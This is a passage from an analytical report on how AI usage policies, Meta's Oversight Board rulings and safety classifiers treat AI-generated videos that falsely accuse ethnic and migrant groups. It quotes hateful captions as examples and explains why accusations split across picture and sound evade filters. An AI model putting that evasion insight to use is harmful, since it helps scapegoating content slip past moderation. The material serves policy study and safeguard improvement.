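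SpaceXSI's policy, by contrast, suggests that defamation requires a real person. It bans "defaming" in general terms, but its more specific clause, on "depicting a person in a defamatory manner" or in a false light, is listed under privacy and publicity rights, which an invented woman doesn't have. A reviewer could still apply the general word "defaming" to B, but its meaning is open to the same doubt as in OpenAI's policy.

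Anthropic bans creating or spreading "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person", and the ban also covers events. This wording is the main reason A is clearly covered in Anthropic's column, since a reviewer can apply it without deciding whether the clip is hateful. A reviewer who thinks "we" refers to the woman's ethnic group can treat the clip as misleading about a group, while one who thinks it refers to her household can treat it as misleading about an event, because the interview never took place.

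A second Anthropic clause bans "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group". Clip A describes petty cheating rather than a conspiracy, and even "they all do it" doesn't claim any coordination. The clause fits the Indian posts about "Rail Jihad" much better, and would also fit a script for the White House's trailer about Somalis. However, the word "meant" again raises the question of motive, and a channel that only wants views could say it meant to target nobody.

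Combining companies' policies can hide these differences. The *Unified Usage Policy* merges the rules of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and has a single category for hate, unfairness and harassment of "individuals or groups". That category is a reasonable summary of what the industry as a whole disapproves of, but it would be a misleading description of OpenAI's current policy, which has no such general clause. A tester who used the merged version could record clip E as a violation of OpenAI's rules without being able to find the rule it violates.

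Clip D is the only one of the five based on a real person, so only it could break a rule about likeness. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers to use its image and video features to "reproduce the likeness of any person" without consent. A documentary maker who uploaded the convicted fraudster's photograph would therefore need the fraudster's permission, even with a label and an accurate script. Oddly, the maker of clip A would not need anyone's permission. The table counts D as not covered on the assumption that it uses an invented face for the offender.

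### Deception

OpenAI's policy bars customers from using its services to "manipulate or deceive people", and lists "deceit" among the examples. This rule is the best argument against clip A, which looks like a news interview and has no label. But "deceive" usually implies a purpose, and plenty of people post sketches with actors and no disclaimer. The maker of A could say it was a sketch and that the viewers fooled themselves. Nothing in the clip itself would show whether that was true, but a reviewer might not believe it, especially if the maker had answered commenters as though the woman were real.

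Anthropic's wording is stricter because it covers "misleading" as well as deceptive information, and content can mislead people even if its maker didn't intend it to. An unlabelled AI-generated street interview with a reporter is misleading because many viewers would reasonably take it for a real one.

Google's section on misinformation has five items, four of which end with "in order to deceive". The item closest to A concerns misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes". A welfare programme is arguably a governmental process, though the phrase seems to be about voting. Another item forbids users to claim that only a human made the content. Posting A without a label isn't quite the same as making that claim, and the policy has no general requirement to disclose AI use. The policy also prohibits "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". A reviewer could cite this to remove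 A, or could decide that it only covers cheating people out of money.

SpaceXSI bans "fabricating" a list of things that includes identities, evidence and "other information". The clause is probably about forgery, because the items around "other information" are documents, signatures and credentials. Read literally, it would cover A, but it would also cover any novel written with Grok. The policy also forbids "not being transparent regarding your use of AI". Its examples are phishing, fake accounts and services that hide who provides them, so the rule may not cover an unlabelled clip, even though the wording seems to.

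The real Atlanta clip is an easier case than A because it shows a Fox 5 microphone. OpenAI bans impersonation. Anthropic's rules on democratic processes ban content that falsely appears to come from a real news outlet. Google's impersonation rule covers only an "individual", which might not include a television station.

A label makes the argument from deception much weaker, and the original Atlanta video, the Minnesota montage and the London clip all had one. A reviewer then has to object to the accusation itself, by calling the clip hate speech under Google's policy or defamation under OpenAI's or SpaceXSI's. Even under Anthropic's policy, a labelled version of A is only arguably a violation. Viewers who know that the interview is staged could still come away with a false idea of the group, but the maker can reply that fiction doesn't inform anybody of anything.

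A few rules cover whether media is identified as AI-generated. SpaceXSI forbids users to remove watermarks or provenance metadata. OpenAI's image and video rules of July 2025 treated hiding the use of AI as a form of misleading content. Those rules no longer appear in the index on OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page, which does list separate rules for advertising, commerce and an agent called Operator. OpenAI's current service terms have a narrower rule for Prompt-to-Voice, which lets developers create a synthetic voice from a written description. Developers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their own users to do the same. If the voice in clip A came from this feature, posting the clip without a label would break that rule, whatever the woman said.

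All of these rules bind only customers, and somebody who reposts a cropped copy may never have been one.

### Satire, public benefit and politics

Anthropic's rule on fake personas makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which doesn't obviously extend to its separate rule on misleading information about groups. Most reviewers would probably apply it to both, since satire that everyone recognises doesn't mislead. The London clip could reasonably qualify because it came from a satirical account and carried a "Made with AI" tag, but Clip A wouldn't because its maker disclosed nothing.

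Google's exceptions are broader and less predictable. The company "may" allow content for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. D is the sort of content these exceptions protect, and so is a version of A that a fraud-prevention trainer shows to caseworkers. It's difficult to see what the public would learn from A if somebody posted it on TikTok, because an invented confession isn't evidence of fraud, though the poster could argue that welfare fraud is real and the public ought to know about it.

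OpenAI's policy has no exception for satire. The company grants exceptions case by case to approved partners, but a comedian is unlikely to apply for one. Because the policy is so short, OpenAI can decide that a joke isn't deceit, but satirists can't know in advance which jokes it will allow.

OpenAI also bans political campaigning, and is stricter about it than the other companies. The Assam branch of the BJP posted "Assam without BJP" a week before an election. If it had made the video with an OpenAI tool, it would have broken this rule even if the video had been accurate and had shown no Muslims. The rule would therefore prohibit some of the most harmful scapegoating media because it is campaign material, regardless of whether it scapegoats anyone. It's less clear that the rule would apply to the White House trailer, because a government promoting its own policy outside an election isn't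 obviously campaigning.

Government customers may also get terms that differ from the public policy. Anthropic says it can tailor its restrictions in contracts with some of them if it judges the safeguards adequate, though that doesn't mean it would let an agency produce propaganda about an ethnic group.

### What the companies said about the food-stamp clips

When Axios asked about the food-stamp clips and similar fakes, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to Sora's watermarks and said that the company would "take action when we detect misuse or receive reports of violations." Google's spokesperson referred to the company's use policy, which bans hate speech and misinformation. In Axios's account, neither spokesperson said whether the clips broke the rules. The clips may or may not count as what OpenAI calls "misuse," and they would violate Google's policy only if Google regards a fake confession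 as hate speech or as a kind of deception the policy bans.

Both companies could have answered this without revealing trade secrets. They may have avoided it because if they said yes, people would ask why the videos got through, and saying no would sound like approval. It's also possible that neither company had decided.

OpenAI acted much more decisively on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. After users made many disrespectful ones, it stopped letting them recreate his likeness, Axios reported. The company could block King by name because he was one identifiable man. That approach doesn't work for videos of invented Black women selling food stamps, and it would be unreasonable to ban all videos of Black women in grocery stores.

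SpaceXSI's rules also give the most protection to people who can be identified. Open Terms Archive notes that from December 2025, media and regulators reported that people were using Grok's tools to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls. The policy of August 2026 forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". The company may have had several reasons for adding this, but a specific rule is easier to write when a regulator is asking about a specific victim.

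### How much the wording can tell us

Companies have rules that they don't publish. In a note on Sora's safeguards published on 23 March 2026, the day before it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI said it had stricter policies for video than for images because of the added realism, motion and sound (summarised in Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*). The public usage policy makes no such distinction, so reviewers and classifiers must have been working from longer guidance. That guidance could well specify whether an invented spokesperson for an ethnic group counts as defamation. If companies published it, several of the "arguable" entries in the table might become a firm yes or no.

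Google's help page on enforcement, also called *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists five examples of activity that its automated systems and human reviewers look for. They include fraud, privacy violations and child sexual abuse material, but not hate speech or false claims about groups. Google surely looks for hate speech too, but the page gives somebody who wants to report clip B no reason to think it's a priority.

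A company can also train its model to follow its rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that many developers use human feedback in training to make their models less likely to produce output that breaks their policies. A model trained this way may refuse requests that the policy allows, or help with requests that the policy forbids, because it learned from examples rather than from the policy's text. Anthropic likewise tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

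The opposite problem is a rule too broad to enforce in full. Applied literally, Anthropic's ban on misleading information about groups, people or events would cover a careless blog post about a football match. The company can't be penalising every such case, so its staff must choose which ones matter, and the policy doesn't explain how. "Clearly covered" in the table therefore means only that Anthropic would be entitled to act on clip A. It might not notice the script or choose to act on it.

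OpenAI used to have more control upfront. Its changelog shows that in February 2021 it clarified that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts weren't allowed, and it shows detailed requirements for individual cases in March. Developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company switched to monitoring for violations with automated and manual methods. Approving each case would be unworkable with more than a billion users, but a reviewer considering a channel's application to mass-produce courtroom videos of Somali defendants would at least have seen the whole plan at once.

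## How have platforms ruled on images that accuse a group?

Once someone posts clip A, the platform's rules matter more than the AI company's. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the best platform to study because outsiders can read much of its reasoning. Users can appeal its moderation decisions to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review them. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and it publishes them with Meta's explanation of what its reviewers did. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt.

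### Which accusations Meta forbids

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids "direct attacks against people", in pictures as well as text, because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste or several other traits. It mostly allows attacks on institutions, so a video that mocks the food-stamp programme is allowed as long as it doesn't attack recipients for their race.

Meta's policy has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the most severe attacks and includes "allegations of serious immorality and criminality." Meta lists two kinds of these allegations, that people are sexual predators or that they are violent criminals such as terrorists and murderers. Tier 2 includes insults, such as allegations of dishonesty and "basic criminality." Welfare fraud belongs in Tier 2 because it is neither violent nor sexual.

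Until 7 January 2025, Tier 1 of Meta's policy included theft. The edit history on Meta's page shows that the older version listed a third kind of criminal, with "thieves" and "bank robbers" as examples. The same entry covered saying that all members of a group are "criminals." Meta deleted the entry when it rewrote the policy, which it had previously called "Hate Speech."

The change matters most for refugees, migrants and asylum seekers. Meta protects them only from Tier 1 attacks, because it wants to leave room for arguments about immigration. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) points out that, as a result, people may now say on Facebook that most migrants are thieves. Saying the same about most Somalis would still break Tier 2, since Meta protects ethnicity and national origin in both tiers. The X user who posted the Minnesota montage asked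 why "these foreign nationals" hadn't been deported. On Facebook, that wording would probably have been safer than "these Somalis".

Meta also distinguishes between what a group *is* and what its members *do*. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) describes Meta's internal guidance on this distinction. Before January 2025, reviewers had to allow "qualified" statements about behaviour, which described what particular people had done and mentioned their religion or ethnicity. They had to remove generalisations about all or most of a group, whether the post said "they are killers" or "they kill". Since 7 January 2025, the guidance no longer prohibits statements about behaviour, even when they cover the whole group, so "they kill" no longer breaks the rule, though "they are killers" still does.

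Finally, Tier 1 applies only to attacks on more than half of a group. If a reviewer can't tell whether a post means most of the group or just some of it, the post stays up. Together, these rules give some odd results:

| Statement | About an ethnic or religious group | About migrants |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of them are murderers" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Some of them are murderers" | Allowed | Allowed |
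| "They all murder people" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Most of them are thieves" | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "They all steal" | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The last row is less certain because the Board's example of an allowed statement was about killing, and a reviewer might still treat "they all steal" as an insult. The table also relies on the Board's April 2025 account of Meta's guidance, which Meta doesn't publish and may have changed since.

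The distinction has a sensible basis, because people need to be able to write about wars and crimes. "Russians killed civilians in this town" reports an event, while "they all murder people" does not. The Board said the distinction causes "significant confusion", because either form can be a dehumanising generalisation.

The distinction works even less well for pictures, which have no nouns or verbs. A picture of a man with a knife shows him doing something, so it looks like a statement about behaviour. The rest of the picture determines whether it is also a statement about men like him.

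Nationality causes a further problem, because the name of a people can also stand for its government. Meta removed three posts that accused nationalities of crimes, then referred them to the Oversight Board. According to *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality*, one said "all Israelis are criminals", another called Americans and Russians criminals, and the third said that all Indians are rapists. The Board found that Meta should have left up the post about Americans and Russians, because its author was most likely criticising the two countries rather than their citizens. It upheld the other two removals.

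Today, "all Israelis are criminals" would fall under Tier 2, because Meta has deleted almost that exact example from Tier 1. The maker of clip A couldn't use the argument about governments, since no viewer would take a woman on a sidewalk to represent a state. But the maker could say the clip targeted the welfare system, and the policy gives that reply some support.

### Four men and a toddler

On 29 July 2024, a British 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in northern England. False rumours immediately spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. People shared one post with this claim more than six million times. Rioters then attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

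Two days after the murders, a Facebook user reposted an image that was probably AI-generated. It shows four bearded Muslim men in white tunics chasing a crying blond toddler in a Union Jack T-shirt past the Houses of Parliament. One of the men has a knife, and a plane is flying towards Big Ben. The caption included the words "Wake up", and the image carried the logo of an account known for anti-immigrant commentary.

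Another user reported the image, but Meta's automated tools found nothing wrong with it. When the user appealed, automated systems upheld that decision. Nobody at Meta looked at the image until the Board selected the case that December, four months after the riots ended.

Meta's staff then agreed with the automated decision. They read the image as a qualified statement about the "Muslim man or men" whom people had wrongly accused of the stabbing. On this reading, Meta could allow the image because it repeated a false rumour about specific people.

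The Board disagreed, mainly because the image doesn't look like the Southport attack. The image shows four men and a boy, whereas Southport had one attacker and the victims were three girls. The attack also had nothing to do with London, and the plane in the image recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Board said the image portrayed Muslims in general as terrorists and a threat to British children. It added that even if the image had shown a single man, it would be "a strange logic" to excuse hate speech by citing disinformation that anti-Muslim prejudice had largely fuelled.

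Meta's point about the timing is reasonable, since anyone who saw the image on 31 July 2024 would have thought of Southport. But the image turns one rumoured Muslim attacker into four and adds a reference to 9/11, so it arguably generalises from a single crime.

The Board also said that the January 2025 changes did not affect the outcome. That is hard to explain if Meta's guidance really allows statements about what a whole group does, because chasing a child with a knife is behaviour. The Board seems to have judged what the image as a whole implies about Muslims, without separating claims about what they are from claims about what they do. That is probably the only workable way to judge a picture.

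A second AI image in the same decision showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the time and place of a protest written over it. Meta found no threat and no target. The Board said this finding "strains credulity" and ordered Meta to remove both images. It blamed the guidance, which Meta had written mainly for text and which reviewers seemed to apply like a checklist.

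The Board therefore recommended that Meta develop "clear and robust criteria" for what counts as a visual allegation of serious criminality. Meta conceded, in a reply added in June 2025 to its page *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), that the guidance "does not explicitly outline visual indicators for criminality," and said it would assess whether it could add some. It worried that a complete list would be hard to write and that people might share images with the same features for acceptable reasons.

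There is little public sign of progress since then. The published policy still doesn't explain when a picture amounts to an accusation of crime, but the Board asked for the criteria to go into the internal guidance, which outsiders can't see. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still working on another recommendation from the riots decision, about testing how well community notes work. The Board counted 73 recommendations in progress as of May 2026, some dating from 2023.

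Even if Meta adopts the criteria, they won't help much with clip A. The Board asked for criteria for *serious* criminality, which under Meta's policy means violence and sexual crime. Clip A is an interview about food stamps, so a reviewer could look for knives, fleeing children and burning buildings and find none of them.

### How many of them does a post accuse?

On the day it published the riots decision, the Board also ruled on an AI image from a German Facebook page. In the image, a blonde, blue-eyed woman holds up her hand in a stop gesture. The text tells people to stop coming to Germany because the country doesn't need any more "gang rape specialists". Small print at the bottom gives the address of an article on the German parliament's website about non-German suspects in gang rapes. The post had about 9,000 views.

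The picture contains no accusation, so the case depended on the text. Meta left the post up because it couldn't tell whether the words referred to all immigrants, most of them or some of them. A majority of the Board thought the phrase was plainly about immigrants in general because it lacked a word like "some". A minority found the post deeply offensive but didn't think it said or implied that most immigrants are rapists. They also pointed out that migration and crime are a legitimate subject in an election campaign.

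The majority recommended that Meta reverse its presumption, so that "immigrants are gang rapists" would break the rule unless the writer made clear that they meant only a minority of immigrants. Meta refused, arguing in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) that the change "could place an undue expectation on users to explain their positions."

This worry is fair, because people say that Germans drink beer without meaning every German, and it would be tiresome if a platform made them add "some" each time. But presuming that posters mean "some" also makes it easy for hostile ones to avoid a violation, because they can leave out the word "all" and most readers will supply it. The "we" in clip A is similarly ambiguous. If Meta's reviewers give it the benefit of the doubt, they have to read the woman as talking about a few people.

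The two sides also disagreed about whether Meta could consider the cumulative effect of hateful posts on its platforms. The majority thought it could, while the minority would have removed these posts only if they incited likely and imminent violence or discrimination. The majority's view would matter a lot for a channel like Judged4life, whose videos accuse Somalis in general only when taken together.

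### A stereotype on Meta's list

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a digitally made image of an older Jewish man laughing with a horned red devil. The caption said that Jews enable every evil force on the planet and blackmail politicians and the media. Another user reported the post as AI-generated. Meta left it up, then removed it after the Oversight Board asked about it, according to the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*. The Board published its short decision on 11 June 2026, according to Meta's page on the case.

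Meta applied the part of Tier 1 that bans "harmful stereotypes" and lists the claim that Jews control financial, political or media institutions. Tier 1's rule on serious criminality wouldn't have covered this caption, because blackmail isn't a violent or sexual crime. An accusation of non-violent wrongdoing can therefore fall under the top tier if it repeats a stereotype that Meta already recognises.

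It's unclear whether Meta's policy also covers the "welfare queen" stereotype. The policy defines harmful stereotypes as dehumanising comparisons that people have used to attack, intimidate or exclude a group. Its list begins with "such as", so it isn't complete, and the "welfare queen" stereotype is old. But an image of a cheat isn't obviously dehumanising. Meta could add the stereotype to its list by name, a much smaller change than rewriting the rule on crime, though this wouldn't do much for groups that became targets more recently, such as Somali daycare owners.

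According to the decision, Meta now relies more on user reports and less on its own searches to find many kinds of violations, including hateful conduct. It made the change to reduce mistakes. This could be a particular problem for scapegoating media, because a user who believes the woman in clip A is real has no reason to report the video as hateful. The Board had separately asked Meta to measure how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts, but Meta declined, citing limited resources.

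### The councillor who never said it

The ruling closest to scapegoating media, dated 17 September 2026, concerns an apparently AI-generated video of a real Labour councillor from Scotland, which a Facebook user posted in November 2025. The video shows her saying, "Refugees are welcome here, even if they rape our women," and adding that white people do that too. The video and its album had more than 5,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

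Like clip A, the video shows somebody admitting the accusation instead of making it. The councillor defends refugees in words that assume they are rapists.

She and another person reported the video as harassment, and both appealed when it stayed up. Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. After the Board picked the case, the company's experts decided the video could stay. Meta said the video was "an assertion against the actions of some refugees" and didn't equate all or most refugees with criminals. The company also thought it was probably meant to be funny.

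Meta read the word "some" into the councillor's fake statement, as it had with the German post. A majority of the Board held that the video accused refugees as a whole of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour, and ordered Meta to remove it as hateful conduct. A minority thought the real target was the politician's supposed views, and that the threshold for removing political speech should be higher.

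The minority's reading has some basis, because the video's maker clearly wanted to make the councillor look monstrous. But the video also attacks refugees, because the joke, if it is one, needs the audience to accept that refugees commit rape. The London clip has the same problem.

The majority's decision depended on the type of crime, because refugees get only Tier 1 protection and rape is a Tier 1 accusation. If the fake councillor had said that refugees were welcome "even if they steal our benefits", the majority would have had no hateful-conduct rule to apply, although the video would have been just as fake and its logic just as insulting.

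The Board also asked whether Meta could have removed the video as misinformation. Most members said no, but they thought it should have had a "High Risk AI" label. Some members preferred a milder label, and others would have removed the video, partly because Meta rarely applies labels. Meta had decided against any label on the grounds that the post was satirical, got little engagement and didn't appear during an election or a crisis, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026).

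On the same day, the Board published a companion decision about an altered interview with a real campaigner. The fake shows her giving health advice while eating junk food, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Board ordered Meta to remove this video too, although it ridicules one woman and doesn't accuse a group. The Board made nine recommendations across the two decisions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. In the councillor case, it asked for wider use of high-risk labels, more steps to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, and heavier penalties for accounts that keep sharing it. It also wants Meta to prioritise AI content that users report, as Bell (2026) notes in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

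Penalties for repeat offenders may be the most useful of these against scapegoating media. Niamh McIntyre, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, made a related argument in a public comment to the Oversight Board on the case. She had spent eight months investigating AI-generated content aimed at British users and interviewed people who make it for money. A Pakistani man behind a page called Britain Today told her team that it earned him $1,500 a month through Meta's payment programme. A Sri Lankan creator claimed to have made $300,000 in total. The team couldn't verify either figure.

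This is much better evidence of a financial motive than anyone has for Judged4life, because the makers described their business themselves. McIntyre wrote that Meta took down many of the posts her team sent it, but only after people had viewed them millions of times. She argued that as long as the pages pay so well, new ones will replace any that Meta removes. Meta has to approve each creator before paying them, so it could check accounts at that stage and cut off their income later if they break its rules, which would let it act on an account's whole output.

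These cases can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate, because the Board picks difficult or important ones. The devil image became a summary decision because Meta had admitted its mistake, and most images that Meta's systems correctly removed or correctly left alone never reach the Board. The automated tools that passed the riots image in 2024 are also old now, and Meta has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But better tools will not settle whether "they" means some refugees or all of them, because in the Board's view Meta's own experts got that wrong.

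### YouTube, TikTok and X

The other large platforms have no equivalent of the Oversight Board, so the main evidence is their written rules. X's fit clip B most closely. As of 2025, its hateful conduct policy forbade claims that members of a protected group are more likely to take part in dangerous or illegal activities. That covers fraud as well as violence, whether the writer says "they are" or "they do". TikTok's 2024 guidelines treated "criminals" as a degrading term when users applied it to a protected group, which would cover "they're all criminals" more clearly than "they all do it". YouTube banned stereotypes that promote hatred of a protected group, so a moderator had to decide whether a stereotype about welfare cheats promotes hatred or only reflects it. All three platforms may have changed their wording since.

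A well-worded rule doesn't guarantee much, since the Minnesota montage still appeared on X and the Atlanta clip still spread on TikTok.

In March 2026, YouTube introduced a tool that lets public figures find and flag deepfakes of themselves, starting with a trial group of politicians, officials and journalists, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. YouTube removes a flagged video unless its free-expression standards protect it, in which case it may only add a label. Because the defendants in Judged4life's courtroom videos are invented, no one can flag those videos as deepfakes of themselves.

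### Clips A and B on Facebook

Clip A would probably stay up. It shows no violent or sexual crime, so Tier 1 doesn't apply unless Meta decides that welfare fraud is one of its harmful stereotypes. Tier 2 bans insults about dishonesty and basic criminality. It can apply to a single person, but only if the post targets them because of a protected trait. Viewers can see the woman's ethnicity, but nobody in the clip mentions it, so a reviewer could easily conclude that she is a dishonest person who happens to belong to a minority. It shouldn't matter that she is invented, since the policy covers attacks "in written or visual form" and doesn't require a real victim.

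Some groups might not pass the first step because Meta may not count them as protected. In another decision, the Oversight Board was concerned that Meta didn't treat Africans as a protected group, even though it protects race and national origin. Meta might therefore not treat a clip in which the woman said "we Africans" as targeting a protected group.

A label is a more realistic outcome for clip A. Meta's test is whether a post creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. A fake interview about food stamps, with a million views during a government shutdown, has a much stronger case for meeting that test than the councillor's video did. The Oversight Board has pressed for more labelling before, including in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

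Clip B's caption, "they all do it", clearly accuses more than half the group. But it describes what they do, and Meta's guidance stopped prohibiting generalisations about a group's behaviour in January 2025, so on a literal reading B stays up too. The caption "they're all cheats" would have broken Tier 2, even though it means the same thing. Under the older rules, B would have been a fairly clear violation, both because it generalised about the whole group's behaviour and because Tier 1 still covered lesser crimes. Meta relaxed those rules less than ten months before the food-stamp clips appeared.

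The Board might well order Meta to remove B. A majority found that "they rape our women" broke the rules, and "they all do it" is no more a statement about behaviour than that. But moderators work from Meta's guidance, and very few posts reach the Board. If the caption said "migrants all do it", even the Board would have little basis for ordering its removal, because Meta's hateful-conduct rules don't protect migrants from accusations of fraud.

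## Do safeguards and classifiers catch it?

A moderator will probably never see clip A unless a user reports it or a classifier flags it. AI companies depend on classifiers even more than platforms do, because outsiders can't report a video that its maker hasn't posted yet. But developers train classifiers to detect particular categories of content, and most lists have no obvious category for a false accusation against a group.

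### What the categories cover

Companies mostly keep the filters inside their own products private, but several publish the categories for filters they offer to other developers. One such list comes from AILuminate, a chatbot safety standard run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It counts an answer as defamation only if it is false and likely to damage a living person's reputation, and it explicitly allows falsehoods that damage a fictional character. Its hate category covers demeaning or dehumanising people for traits such as race or religion, but not for other reasons, such as criminal history. Clip A invites contempt for a woman because she cheats and leaves viewers to connect the cheating with her ethnicity, so neither category covers it.

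AILuminate's category for non-violent crime might catch clip A by accident. It forbids answers that encourage or endorse fraud, and "that's how we get by" could pass for a mild endorsement. But clip C has the same script, so a filter that flagged A for this reason would flag C too. Under AILuminate's guidelines, human raters also mark truly ambiguous answers as acceptable and let characters in a story say things that a chatbot shouldn't say in its own voice. Those rules make sense for chatbots, but both make raters more likely to accept a fictional confession.

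Meta trained its Llama Guard 4 classifier on the same list. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines defamation as content "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation", and hate as content that demeans or dehumanises. A longer description in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds that models should not create "content that perpetuates negative stereotypes." Clip A arguably breaks that rule. Developers can use either description or write their own, so whether the classifier covers clip A depends partly on which they choose. The bigger problem is that Llama Guard 4 doesn't support images made with generative AI, according to the same page.

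OpenAI's free moderation tool for developers, omni-moderation, has no defamation category. Its hate category covers content that promotes hate based on race, religion, nationality and similar traits, but OpenAI lists it as text only. An image sent without text gets a hate score of 0 no matter what it shows. According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page, the tool doesn't accept sound or video, so to check a video, a developer would have to send still frames and a transcript.

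Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's equivalent, has no defamation category either, but its hate category fits better. Microsoft's *Harm categories* rates text from 0 to 7 and puts "stereotypical characterization" at level 3. One of its low-severity examples for pictures with text is an ordinary photo of a person with a caption about maths grades, in which the speaker cheerfully confirms a stereotype about Asians. This is close to clip A, although the caption names the group and the woman in A never does. A customer who blocks only medium severity and above would let both through.

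| Tool | Hate | Defamation | What it checks | Clip A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Demeaning or dehumanising people for a protected trait | False and damaging claims about a living person | Chatbot answers | Probably not covered |
| Llama Guard 4 | The same, plus negative stereotypes in the longer version | The same | Text, or text with images, but not AI-generated images | Arguable under the longer version |
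| omni-moderation | Promoting hate based on a protected trait | None | Text and images, but only text for hate | Probably not covered |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Attacks and discriminatory language, including stereotypes | None | Text and images | Possibly low severity |

Language also limits what filters catch. According to Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels*, the company trained and tested its text filters for hate in eight languages, which do not include Hindi or Somali. Llama Guard 4 supports Hindi, but its average recall (the share of violating items it catches) is 43% across seven languages other than English, compared with 69% in English. Its average recall for prompts with a single image is 41%. These figures are averages over 13 categories, so recall for hate could be much higher or lower.

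The filters inside a video generator can be more thorough than these public tools, as Sora's output check was.

### Why an accusation without slurs is hard to detect

If a developer checks clip A with one filter for the transcript and another for the frames, both filters can work as intended and still pass the clip. In the transcript, the speaker talks about selling her benefits but never mentions her ethnicity, so the text filter has no group to connect with the accusation. The frames show a woman, a sidewalk and a microphone, but no accusation.

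Text filters rely heavily on the group and the insult appearing together, as OpenAI's account of its own training illustrates. Classifiers can learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of hate. To counter this, OpenAI wrote artificial sentences that called something selfish or foolish, and labelled them hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as a blanket. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But this training doesn't prepare a filter for clip A, in which the group and the accusation never appear in the same sentence.

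Even a model that examines picture and sound together has to interpret the ambiguous "we" and infer the woman's ethnicity from her appearance. Companies have good reasons to be wary of building systems that sort people by race.

Even if a filter interpreted the clip perfectly, it couldn't determine from the clip alone that it is false. Meta acknowledges that judging defamation may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where defamation is a serious concern. An AI company checking its own output has the advantage of knowing that the video is AI-generated, but that doesn't distinguish clip A from clip D, which is also AI-generated but depicts a real conviction. A filter would need court records, or at least the user's sources, to tell them apart.

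The remaining clues, such as clip B's caption, are often outside the file. The news also changes what a clip conveys. A fake courtroom scene with a Somali defendant would have meant much less to viewers before Shirley's daycare video than it did a month after it.

Platforms catch some other kinds of content more simply, by comparing each upload with digital fingerprints of known files. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one shared database of extremist material had over 2.3 million fingerprints in early 2024, covering 408,000 distinct items. A platform could remove copies of the Atlanta clip this way once a fact-checker had debunked it, but a newly generated confession has a new fingerprint, even if the script is the same. Kelley and colleagues explain that hateful content is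 too varied for matching alone, so platforms mostly rely on classifiers and user reports.

### What research systems achieve

Researchers have studied hate speech that contains no slurs for years, at first in text. The datasets Latent Hatred (2021) and ToxiGen (2022) contain large collections of such statements for training and testing classifiers. Later benchmarks such as ImpliHateVid (2025) cover video, and the newest studies test general AI models that can watch a clip and answer questions about it.

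Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, studied videos built much like clip A. By their definition, each part is harmless alone, but two or more together are harmful. The parts can be successive scenes, or the picture and the sound. The researchers used AI agents to plan and generate 9,725 videos, including harmless ones for comparison, and had people check them all.

Twenty people also judged a sample of 144 videos, some of them real ones from social media. Those who watched complete videos called 98% of the harmful picture-and-sound videos harmful, but those who got only the separate parts, in shuffled order, did so for about 4%.

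The AI models missed most of the harm that people recognized in silent videos whose meaning builds up over several scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 20.7% of the harmful videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.9% and GPT-5.4 11.2%. For discrimination, the category closest to scapegoating, the figures were 15.3%, 9.5% and 1.3%. Nearly all the models' mistakes were failures to flag harmful videos, since all three correctly passed at least 97% of the harmless ones.

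Models released since then may do better. The videos also rely on devices such as analogy and metaphor, which differ from a false confession to fraud. Wang and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by keeping only videos whose parts looked harmless. But they found the same weakness on real videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, so the use of artificial videos doesn't fully explain the low scores.

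A more careful procedure can make classification much more accurate. In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 short videos from Chinese and international platforms and built a system to detect harmful ones. A model first picks the most likely type of harm, then checks the video against detailed criteria and examples for that type. It also gets written descriptions of the speaker's tone and any background sounds, which a transcript leaves out. The system correctly sorted 91% of the videos into harmful and harmless. The same underlying model, given the same frames, transcripts and criteria but without these additions, managed 74%.

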